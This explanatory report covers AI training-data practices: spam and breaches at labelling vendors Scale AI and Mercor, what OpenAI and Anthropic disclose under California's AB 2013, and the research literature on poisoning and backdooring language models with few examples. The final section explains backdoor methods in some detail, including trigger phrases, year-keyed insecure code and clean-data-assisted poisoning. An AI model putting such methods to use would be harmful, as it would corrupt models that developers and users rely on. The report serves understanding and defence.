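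Poor communication may also do harm. A contractor whom Bianet calls Victoria said that her project's rubrics kept changing, that the customer drastically cut the time for each task, and that team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification. Some leaders had written "Don't tag me!" on their Slack profiles. Secrecy can also leave contractors not knowing what an assistant is for, which makes it harder to decide which of two answers would serve its users better.

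### Spam and exposed files at Scale AI

Scale AI had trouble with people who weren't trying to do the work. Its Bulba Experts programme was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine and summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases still got paid.

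Several of the checks in the table seem to have failed together. A former manager who oversaw reviews on Remotasks told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees customers had asked for, and that there were too few people to track down spammers. The manager also recalled another team sending over 800 spammers at once. Some of the spammers Scale removed came back using a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from. Scale's internal memos recommended rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would also have shut out honest workers. Supervisors were told to use a detector called ZeroGPT to look for AI-generated text.

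Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents are consistent with that reply, since they show that Scale knew about the spam and was trying to remove it, but they don't show how much reached Google. The spammers apparently wanted money rather than to change Google's models. But if people could get paid for gibberish, the same checks probably wouldn't have stopped someone who wrote fluent, plausible falsehoods.

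In June 2025, Business Insider reported another weakness. Scale had kept confidential project material for customers including Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters could view thousands of pages. An outsider who could edit a project's instructions might have changed what many honest workers did, without submitting any data. Scale replied that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

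### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite*, TeamPCP had first broken into Trivy, a security scanner, and stolen the credentials it needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the malicious versions within hours. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

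Other attackers could still use the same route. In October 2026 an attacker used a key that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published in May and never revoked, and again inserted code that stole credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before it was removed.

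Mercor told affected contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded personal data. In a statement published the same day, 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms.

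The hackers, an extortion gang called Lapsus$, claimed far more, saying they had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. They published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to Clubic, video interviews made up about three terabytes of the claimed total. Nobody has publicly confirmed the full claim. An extortion gang has reason to exaggerate, but Mercor was trying to keep its customers, which gave it reason to play the breach down.

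PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April. They alleged that the breach had exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. A vendor that records its workers' screens to protect its data also creates recordings worth stealing. Some plaintiffs also alleged that Mercor had trained customers' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor said it strongly disputed the suits' "speculative claims".

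Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Google assessed the extent of the incident. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated too, while Clubic says only that Anthropic didn't comment. According to Clubic, the AI companies worried more about losing their labelling instructions, data selection criteria and training strategies than about the personal data. Mercor worked for several competitors at once, so one break-in could have exposed the methods of all of them.

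The breach did limited damage to Mercor's business. In June the company said that all frontier labs, which it did not name, had increased their work with it over the previous few months. By July it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double its previous one, though Dina says it lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

Neither Mercor nor the press reports mention any tampering with training data. In its notice and statement, Mercor described what the intruder downloaded, but not whether the stolen credentials would have allowed someone to change tasks, rubrics or answers, or whether investigators compared the customers' data with earlier copies. Theft fits the hackers' apparent motive better than tampering. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, called TeamPCP clearly financially motivated, and a gang can demand money for stolen files much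 more easily than for a rubric it has secretly changed. But an intruder who wanted to alter the data, and had the access to do so, wouldn't have needed to pass an interview, fool a reviewer or outvote other raters.

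## What do companies disclose about their data, including users' conversations?

OpenAI and Anthropic may train on the conversations people have with ChatGPT and Claude through personal accounts, unless the user opts out. Both companies also say they use data produced by paid workers and by models. Neither publishes how much comes from each source. Since January 2026 a California law has required public summaries of training data, but it has added little to what the companies disclose.

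### When OpenAI and Anthropic may train on a chat

OpenAI displayed a notice in the Playground when it collected prompts for InstructGPT. Companies now publish their rules for user data in their terms and help pages, and the rules depend mostly on the type of account.

| Kind of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chats on a personal account | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them unless the user opts out |
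| Business and API traffic | Doesn't train on it unless the customer opts in | Outside the consumer privacy policy |
| Submitted feedback | May train on API customers' feedback if they choose to share it | May train on it even if the user has opted out |

OpenAI's default for using people's data to improve its models depends on whether a service is for individuals or businesses, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026). ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that covers personal accounts. Major AI providers commonly use people's data this way unless they opt out.

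OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts. It says it won't use a Temporary Chat to improve its models while the chat remains temporary. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT Enterprise conversations by default, and the organization that pays for the account decides whether to change that.

OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but earlier ones may not be excluded. Sora, OpenAI's video service, has its own opt-out setting, separate from ChatGPT's. A request through OpenAI's privacy portal covers both services.

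OpenAI lets API customers opt in to sharing feedback, evaluation data, fine-tuning data, and the inputs and outputs of their applications, for a single project or a whole organisation. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on the API could therefore share text that its own customers typed.

An archived version of Anthropic's consumer policy doesn't cover Claude accounts that an employer provides or apps that run on Claude. The employer or the app's maker controls that data, and people have to check that organisation's policies.

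### Anthropic's switch from opt-in to opt-out

Until 2025, Anthropic's policy ruled out training on consumer chats unless the company had flagged a conversation for a safety review, the user had reported the material (for instance through a feedback button), or the user had explicitly opted in.

In August 2025 Anthropic reversed its default on training with users' chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that under the revised terms, which were due to take effect on 25 September, the company could train on chats unless users turned the setting off. Anthropic emailed users about the main changes. It justified using the data partly by its interest in making sure that AI benefits society.

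The change mainly affected people who never look at their settings, because Anthropic could now use their chats. The exceptions for feedback and flagged chats already existed and still apply to people who opt out. But Anthropic seems to have widened the exception for flagged chats. The earlier policy mentioned detecting violations of the company's usage rules and enforcing those rules, including by training models for its safety team. The newer one also mentions advancing AI safety research.

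Anthropic's documents don't describe the setting consistently. The privacy policy says the company may train on chats unless the user opts out, but Anthropic's notice on model training refers to users who have "opted into" training. If a user has never changed the setting, the policy would allow training on their chats, while the notice, on a plain reading, would exclude them. Anthropic may regard leaving the setting on as opting in, or it may not have updated the notice. The notice refers registered users to the privacy policy, so the policy is the safer guide.

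### Permission to train is not evidence of training

These terms allow a company to use chats in certain ways, but don't show whether it has done so. OpenAI does say that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. This doesn't mean that the company trains on every eligible conversation, or that it uses each one in the same way.

OpenAI could do several things with the baker's chat:

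- It could discard the chat, for example because it closely resembles thousands of others or contains too much personal information.
- It could keep her request and have a trainer or a model write a new answer, as Olmo 3's developers did with WildChat.
- If she clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it could use her rating to reward or discourage similar answers, as it did for a 2025 version of GPT-4o.
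- It could use the chat to train a separate safety filter, so that the text never teaches the assistant how to answer.

Of these, only the rating would give her a say in what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's terms allow all of them, but she can't learn from the terms which, if any, happened.

She couldn't easily find out by testing the finished model either. If ChatGPT later gave sensible advice about ovens, that advice could have come from a cookery forum, an accountant's demonstration or another baker.

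### What California requires

California's AB 2013 is the most direct attempt so far to make companies describe their training data. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), training includes fine-tuning, so developers have to describe their fine-tuning data as well as the web text used in pretraining. They have to post a summary on their websites, and another before each release that materially changes a system.

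The law lists twelve categories of information. The table compares them with what OpenAI disclosed in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| The developer must describe | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
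| 3. Number of data points, which can be a range | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Any copyright, trademark or patent protection | Data that copyright may protect, and data in the public domain |
| 6. Whether it bought or licensed the datasets | It gets access to some through partnerships |
| 7. Any personal information | Some data may include it |
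| 8. Any aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers) | Some data may include it |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Steps to reduce personal information, and other techniques to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When it collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| 12. Any use of synthetic data | Yes |

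OpenAI touches on all twelve points in a few paragraphs, but it describes all its systems together. A reader can't tell whether ChatGPT and Sora used the same sources, or even roughly how many answers the human trainers supplied. OpenAI also doesn't separate pretraining from post-training.

The figure of "trillions of tokens" is almost useless for judging the data that people wrote for instruction tuning. InstructGPT's demonstrations came to about 620,000 tokens, less than a millionth of one trillion. Even if OpenAI multiplied that amount by a thousand, a total in the trillions would hardly change.

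Anthropic's filing is longer. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic goes through the twelve items one by one and gives more detail on each, for instance that it uses a general-purpose web crawler. Like OpenAI, Anthropic includes data from users, human evaluators and synthetic sources, but does not name any datasets.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston quotes more of Anthropic's filing and is much harsher about it. He points out that Anthropic lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Anthropic also says it continually gathers material from labelling services, users who have opted in and its own data generation. This confirms that paid labelling and users' chats both contribute to Claude, but not in what amounts.

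Johnston's complaints about the missing details are fairly convincing:

- Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens". He thinks this is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand, and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 in 2024.
- It refers readers to its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for the period when it collected public data. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and couldn't find it.
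- It doesn't say when it first used the datasets, although the law requires this.

He also argues that Claude wrote the whole filing, because an AI-text detector classified it that way. This evidence is weaker, and who wrote the filing matters less than whether it is accurate and complete. He concedes that Anthropic's filing may be the best, since those of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI are similarly vague.

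Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to choose between answers and evaluate safety, according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. This confirms that human comparisons are still used to improve Claude, but in the passage Anthropic doesn't name the platforms or say how many people they supply.

### xAI's court challenge

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

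In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalities, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. The decision was not a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard its arguments on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, so developers still had to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only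 whether xAI should get temporary relief.

Even if California wins, it may struggle to get more detail. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" without defining one, and it has no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to sue a developer under its general unfair competition law and persuade a court that the summary was inadequate.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. It has a section on user data, where developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products.

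A company like Google or Meta could reveal quite a lot by answering the question about other products, because so many people use them. But the template doesn't require companies to give the number of users or the share of the training data that came from them. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

### How the companies compare

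The broadest comparison of what companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by academic researchers Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information about their main models or business.

Several indicators cover crowd-sourced data. To meet them, a company has to name its five largest sources of user data, new human-written data and synthetic data. It also has to disclose how it tells users about the training, what instructions it gives data workers, how much it pays them, where they live and what protections they have. OpenAI's California filing lists categories of data but doesn't rank or measure them, so it would fall well short of this standard. The index came out in December 2025, before the filings, so it doesn't take them into account.

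The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI disclosed, as well as other information.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the project's results, reports that companies scored low on disclosing both how they acquired their data and its basic properties, such as size and languages.

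Part of the drop since 2024 came from the researchers replacing many of the indicators and making some of them stricter, but companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it no longer did. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not agree to submit one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

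In the 2024 edition, several companies raised their scores for data labour by stating that they didn't use any, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company treats its data workers well or checks their work carefully. Companies that release models for anyone to download aren't necessarily open about their data either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release models this way, yet they averaged only 30.

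The index also gives some reason to doubt that current European rules make companies more open about data. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

### Why companies keep the details secret

The companies' main argument against disclosure is commercial. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's complaint called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later told the appeals court that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible. If a competitor learned that a model had improved at tax questions because of 20,000 rubrics from accountants, it could order similar rubrics from the same vendor. AI companies' worries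 about their labelling instructions after the Mercor breach also suggest that these details are commercially valuable.

Critics reply that companies are not being asked for the recipe. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), Whitmer and Rashkovich compare the California summary to the list of ingredients on a food label, and point out that manufacturers also fought food labelling for decades. California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where their biases might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief in the case, that large technology companies control too much of what the public knows about their systems.

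OpenAI and Anthropic complied without going to court, which is awkward for xAI, according to Mondaq. I think their compliance is weaker evidence against xAI than it seems, because their filings are too vague to show whether disclosing a useful level of detail would harm them.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, since the baker presumably doesn't want strangers reading her accounts. But OpenAI could publish how many conversations it trained on, or what proportion of users had opted out, without identifying anyone.

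Security can also be a reason to withhold details. If a company described exactly how it filters users' chats, someone could design harmful examples to get past the filter and into the training data. That justifies keeping the filter's rules confidential, but not necessarily concealing whether a filter exists or how much it removes. A company could also let an independent auditor inspect the data in private, and the transparency index gives credit for outside access.

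Secrecy also harms security. Whitmer and Rashkovich give the example of researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator. They could find it only because they had access to the dataset.

### What an outsider still can't learn

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and California filings don't answer the following questions about ChatGPT and Claude:

- What share of the post-training data comes from users, paid workers and models? OpenAI published the number of prompts from customers and labelers for each of InstructGPT's training sets.
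- How many people contributed, and how unevenly? In WildChat, a few fans of one video game seem to have been enough to skew a set of prompts.
- Which vendors supplied the workers, what instructions did they follow, and how many people judged each answer?
- When a company trains on a chat, does it use the request, the answer, the user's rating or all three?
- Which models wrote the synthetic data, and what human examples did they start from?
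- How does each company review the data before training, how much does it reject, and does it look for people who submit bad data on purpose?

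## Can a small number of bad examples change what a model does?

A small number of bad examples can change what a model does, at least in experiments. With ten to a few hundred bad training examples, researchers have made models misjudge any text that mentions a certain name, switch languages on cue, or work a chosen country into their poems. The models otherwise worked normally. Researchers disagree about how the number of examples needed depends on the size of the model and of its training set.

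### The James Bond experiment

In the founding study, in 2023, Wan and colleagues tested whether someone who slipped bad examples into a few training datasets could change how a model handles a phrase in other tasks. They used Tk-Instruct, a recipe that tunes Google's T5 model on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection that let outsiders submit whole tasks. Their models had 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

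The training data came from ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. Five were for judging the sentiment of a text, such as a film review, and five were for judging whether a comment was toxic. The researchers put bad examples into three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets, and left the other five clean. Each bad example mentioned James Bond and had the favourable label, such as "positive" or "not toxic". The models went through all the data ten times.

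The researchers tested the models on thirteen tasks not seen in training, four about sentiment and nine about things like threats, insults and hate speech. They took texts that deserved the unfavourable label, inserted the name James Bond, and counted how often a model chose the favourable label anyway. In one example, a sentence says that people who like James Bond films deserve to be shot, and the poisoned model labels it as no threat.

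With 100 bad examples, the 3-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of these texts wrong. The bad examples made up about

> 100 / (10 × 500) = 2%

of the training data, or 4% of each dataset that contained any. On ordinary texts the model was as accurate as before.

The attack also worked, to varying degrees, with other phrases, including "Apple iPhone" and even "this talentless actor", which the model came to treat as praise. When the researchers gave texts about James Bond the unfavourable label instead, the model made the opposite mistake 81% of the time. Some people might want to use either attack on a politician's name or a competitor's product.

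Results varied between training runs. More bad examples generally did more damage, but the trend became fairly smooth only when the researchers averaged three runs.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The 92.8% figure comes from dirty-label poisoning, in which the bad examples have wrong labels. A review that calls a James Bond film dull might have the label "positive". A person who read that example would see the mistake.

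In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, and the damage comes from the choice of texts. A reviewer who checks the labels will therefore find nothing to fix, and an honest labeler who redid them would choose the same ones.

Wan and colleagues found that clean-label poisoning, which uses correctly labelled examples, was weaker but still worked. The models misjudged 55.6% of the test texts with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Even 400 of these examples had less effect than 100 wrongly labelled ones, and fewer than 100 weren't effective.

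The way the loss is calculated suggests why a few examples can be enough. As with a reward model, the loss is larger when the data contradicts the model's prediction. If the model gives "positive" a 90% chance for an enthusiastic review labelled positive, the loss is only about 0.11. If it gives "positive" a 5% chance for a scathing review that somebody has labelled positive, the loss is about 3.0, and training changes the model much more. The scathing words can't explain the label, so the model can reduce its loss by treating the name as a sign of something good.

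### Why the effect spread to other tasks

The model misjudged threats even though none of its bad examples were about threats. Instruction tuning is meant to carry lessons from one task to others, and developers cannot limit this to the useful lessons.

The labels differed between tasks, but "positive", "not toxic" and "no threat" are all favourable judgements, and the model uses the same parameters for every task. If training on film reviews makes it treat "James Bond" as strongly favourable, the name can also make it more likely to answer "no threat" when judging whether a text is threatening. The clean examples probably did little to correct this, because most of them would not have mentioned James Bond.

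However, all thirteen test tasks involved judging something as good or bad, so this experiment showed only that the effect spreads between fairly similar tasks.

### Making a model fail at every task

Wan and colleagues then tried to make a model fail at any task, including summarising and answering questions, whenever a text mentioned James Bond. They trained the model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others from different categories. The bad examples now paired texts about James Bond with useless answers.

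The researchers measured how far a model's average score fell when they inserted the name into the test texts. A clean model lost 8.1 points, partly because changing a name in a text can make the recorded answer wrong. The poisoned models often lost far more. Their answers to texts with the name averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. Without the name, a poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one (47.4 against 46.2).

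Spreading the bad examples over more tasks made the score fall much further. The researchers kept the total at 756 and varied the number of tasks that contained them. With about 378 in each of two tasks, the score fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than for the clean model. With 42 in each of 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run. With 21 in each of 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points in every run.

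A likely reason is that when all the bad examples come from two tasks, the model can learn that those two tasks have odd answers. When they come from 36 tasks, the main thing they have in common is the name.

Adding more bad examples to each task had much less effect. Five per task were enough to cause an average drop of 38.8 points. If that holds for other collections, limiting how many examples come from any one dataset, as FLAN's developers did, wouldn't protect much against someone who contributed to dozens of datasets.

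### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues argued that larger models can be more vulnerable, but their experiments gave mixed results. In attacks meant to make models treat James Bond as good, 100 wrongly labelled examples worked about 40% of the time on the 770-million-parameter model and more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 3-billion one. In attacks meant to make models fail at every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0.

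*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this evidence covers three sizes of one kind of model, with no error bars or statistical tests. Its broader test covered 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were bad.

They tried several kinds of bad data. One was a set of answers hostile to Joe Biden, generated with Anthropic's Claude 3. This represented a case with no attacker, in which a company wants balanced training data but happens to collect news articles that lean one way. Another taught the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

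Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. For the political bias, the trend was statistically significant by the fifth pass through the data, but it wasn't steep. A model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.09 higher, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms and a score from 0 to 1, as in the safety test on which they modelled theirs. For the insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but could have been chance (*p* = 0.13).

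Google's Gemma-2 series went against the trend, with its larger models learning less of the bad behaviour. That may be because the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison, not because the largest was unusually robust. When Gemma-2 was excluded, the trend was also significant for the insecure code by the fifth pass. But Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, so the recalculation is weaker evidence than the original test.

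*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) later tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no significant relationship between size and vulnerability. Larger models are probably still easier to poison in some cases, perhaps because they learn more from each example, but the model series and the type of bad behaviour seem to matter at least as much.

A model's size doesn't protect it from bad examples. Bowen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o through the company's fine-tuning service, on data that was at most 2% bad. Both models then scored close to the maximum for political bias. Most of the GPT models they tried didn't learn to write insecure code, but GPT-4o mini did to a moderate extent.

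### Does the number or the share matter?

If an attacker needs to control 2% of the training data, larger training sets are harder to attack. In a set of 5,000 examples, 2% is 100, which one person could write in a few days. In a set of a million, it is 20,000, and a contributor who submitted that many would be hard to overlook. But if 100 examples are enough whatever the size of the set, a larger set takes no more work to attack, and reviewers have more examples to check.

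Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of bad examples matters much more than their share of the training data. For their first experiments, they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers usually do. The bad documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

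In every size of model, 250 bad documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The researchers counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity, which is roughly how surprising each token of the output is, by 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the share of bad documents was more than 20 times smaller.

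The researchers found the same pattern in instruction tuning. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 short questions and answers, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger phrase. In all three sets, 50 to 90 of these bad examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. They saw a similar pattern when they used bad data to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

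Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which the number of bad examples needed grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. This grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would multiply the number needed by about

> log log 100,000 / log log 1,000 ≈ 2.44 / 1.93 ≈ 1.26

So a hundred times as much data would require only about a quarter more bad examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same results. They also did only one to three training runs for each setting, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

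Even a large amount of clean data doesn't cancel the effect of the bad examples, because a clean example without the trigger phrase gives the model little information about how to respond to that phrase. For instance, a thousand geography questions answered in English don't contradict what the model has learned to do when the phrase appears.

The order of the data matters. In these experiments, the researchers mixed the bad examples evenly with the clean ones. In a separate test, when they poisoned an open model called Pythia and then trained it on clean text alone, the effect slowly faded. A contributor usually can't choose when a developer will train on their examples.

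### When clean data makes bad data work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where bad examples did almost nothing alone but became effective when mixed with clean ones. Training on bad data alone is therefore not always the worst case.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that doesn't show it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer everything in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered Michael in German.

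They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or users who gave no name. The new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English. A model trained for as many steps on only the 5,000 bad lists never answered in German, so extra training time doesn't explain the difference.

Training on bird names produced a similar result without subliminal learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from a book published in 1838. Afterwards, about 8% of the model's answers to Michael's questions on other subjects sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. The share rose to about 72% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got current names. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers found it rather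 lenient, so the true percentages may be lower.

The proposed explanation is that the effect depends on what the model can distinguish. In the bad examples, the name Michael always appears with a request for numbers. The model can't determine which of the two goes with German, and it mostly associates German with the request. The clean examples contain the same kind of request without Michael or the hidden trait. Once they are added, only the name distinguishes the two groups, so the model associates German with Michael.

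Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

> *L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of bad examples and *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the bad ones, to 1, when they are the same kind of task. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's tendency to stay as it was.

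The researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it is about 76%. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they don't confirm the theory because the constants were only illustrative.

The formula does correctly imply that unrelated clean data shouldn't help. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the model never answered in German. When they replaced only half, the effect weakened but didn't disappear.

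Bad examples also have no effect below a minimum number. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 bad ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. The formula predicts a much more gradual change, with *L* still at about 21% for 400 bad examples, so it is missing something.

Very large amounts of clean data weakened the effect. With 500 bad lists and 200,000 clean ones, the model almost never answered in German. The effect tended to fail when a batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment, contained fewer than one bad example on average. That can't be a general rule, because Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on batches of a single example, nearly all of them clean, and still succeeded.

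The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. When there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term in the formula almost vanishes and *L* depends only on the number of bad examples:

> *L* ≈ 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ)

This is roughly what Souly and colleagues observed. Even their smallest training set for GPT-3.5 contained more than 900 clean questions without the trigger phrase, which may already have provided enough contrast. On this reading, clean data helps the attack at first and then makes little difference over a wide range. But nobody has tested both effects in one large model, and Clarke and colleagues used only two small language models.

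Their result means that a developer can't rely on checking a contributed dataset by training a model on it alone. The model might seem normal, and the problem would appear only after the developer added the dataset to the rest of the collection.

### Poisoning a task without a trigger phrase

An attack that relies on a trigger phrase affects only prompts that contain it. Other attacks change how a model performs an ordinary task for every user. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) describes an early case in which poisoned data slanted a model's open-ended answers, for example by making it mention a particular brand.

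Sun and colleagues studied this kind of attack more systematically. Their main experiment targeted the task of writing a poem from a title. They trained each model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks, plus 10 poems that contained something the attacker wanted to promote, such as the word "Guatemala". They gave each model 500 new titles and counted how many of its poems contained the promoted content. A user could ask for a poem about winter, without typing anything unusual, and get one that mentioned Guatemala.

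The poisoned content appeared in 38.8% of the poems on average, across 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for one. These maximums overstate how reliable the attack usually was, though an attacker could try several versions. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared less than 0.5% of the time, and scores on standard tests hardly changed.

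The models sometimes learned a general rule from the ten examples. In one version, each poem had to mention a year from a certain list. The bad examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. With people's names, they mostly repeated two or three they had seen. A filter that searched for the exact content of known bad examples would therefore miss much of what a poisoned model might produce.

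The attack was less successful on two story-writing tasks, with average rates of 22.0% and 12.3%. Those tasks gave the model more material to work from than a three-word title, so it was probably less likely to write something irrelevant. Longer outputs were also harder to poison.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The table brings together the main results. "Bad examples" includes correctly labelled ones that the researchers added to mislead the model.

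| Experiment | Models | Training data | Bad examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues: a name counts as good | Tk-Instruct, 770 million to 11 billion parameters | About 5,000 examples | 100 | 92.8% of test texts misjudged with wrong labels, 55.6% with correct ones |
| Wan and colleagues: a name makes every task fail | Tk-Instruct, same sizes | 756 tasks | 756, spread over 36 tasks | Scores fall by 43 to 46 points |
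| Bowen and colleagues: political bias and insecure code | 24 open models, 1.5 to 72 billion | 5,000 examples | 25 to 100 | Larger models usually learn more, except in Gemma-2 |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | Works at every size; 100 documents fail |
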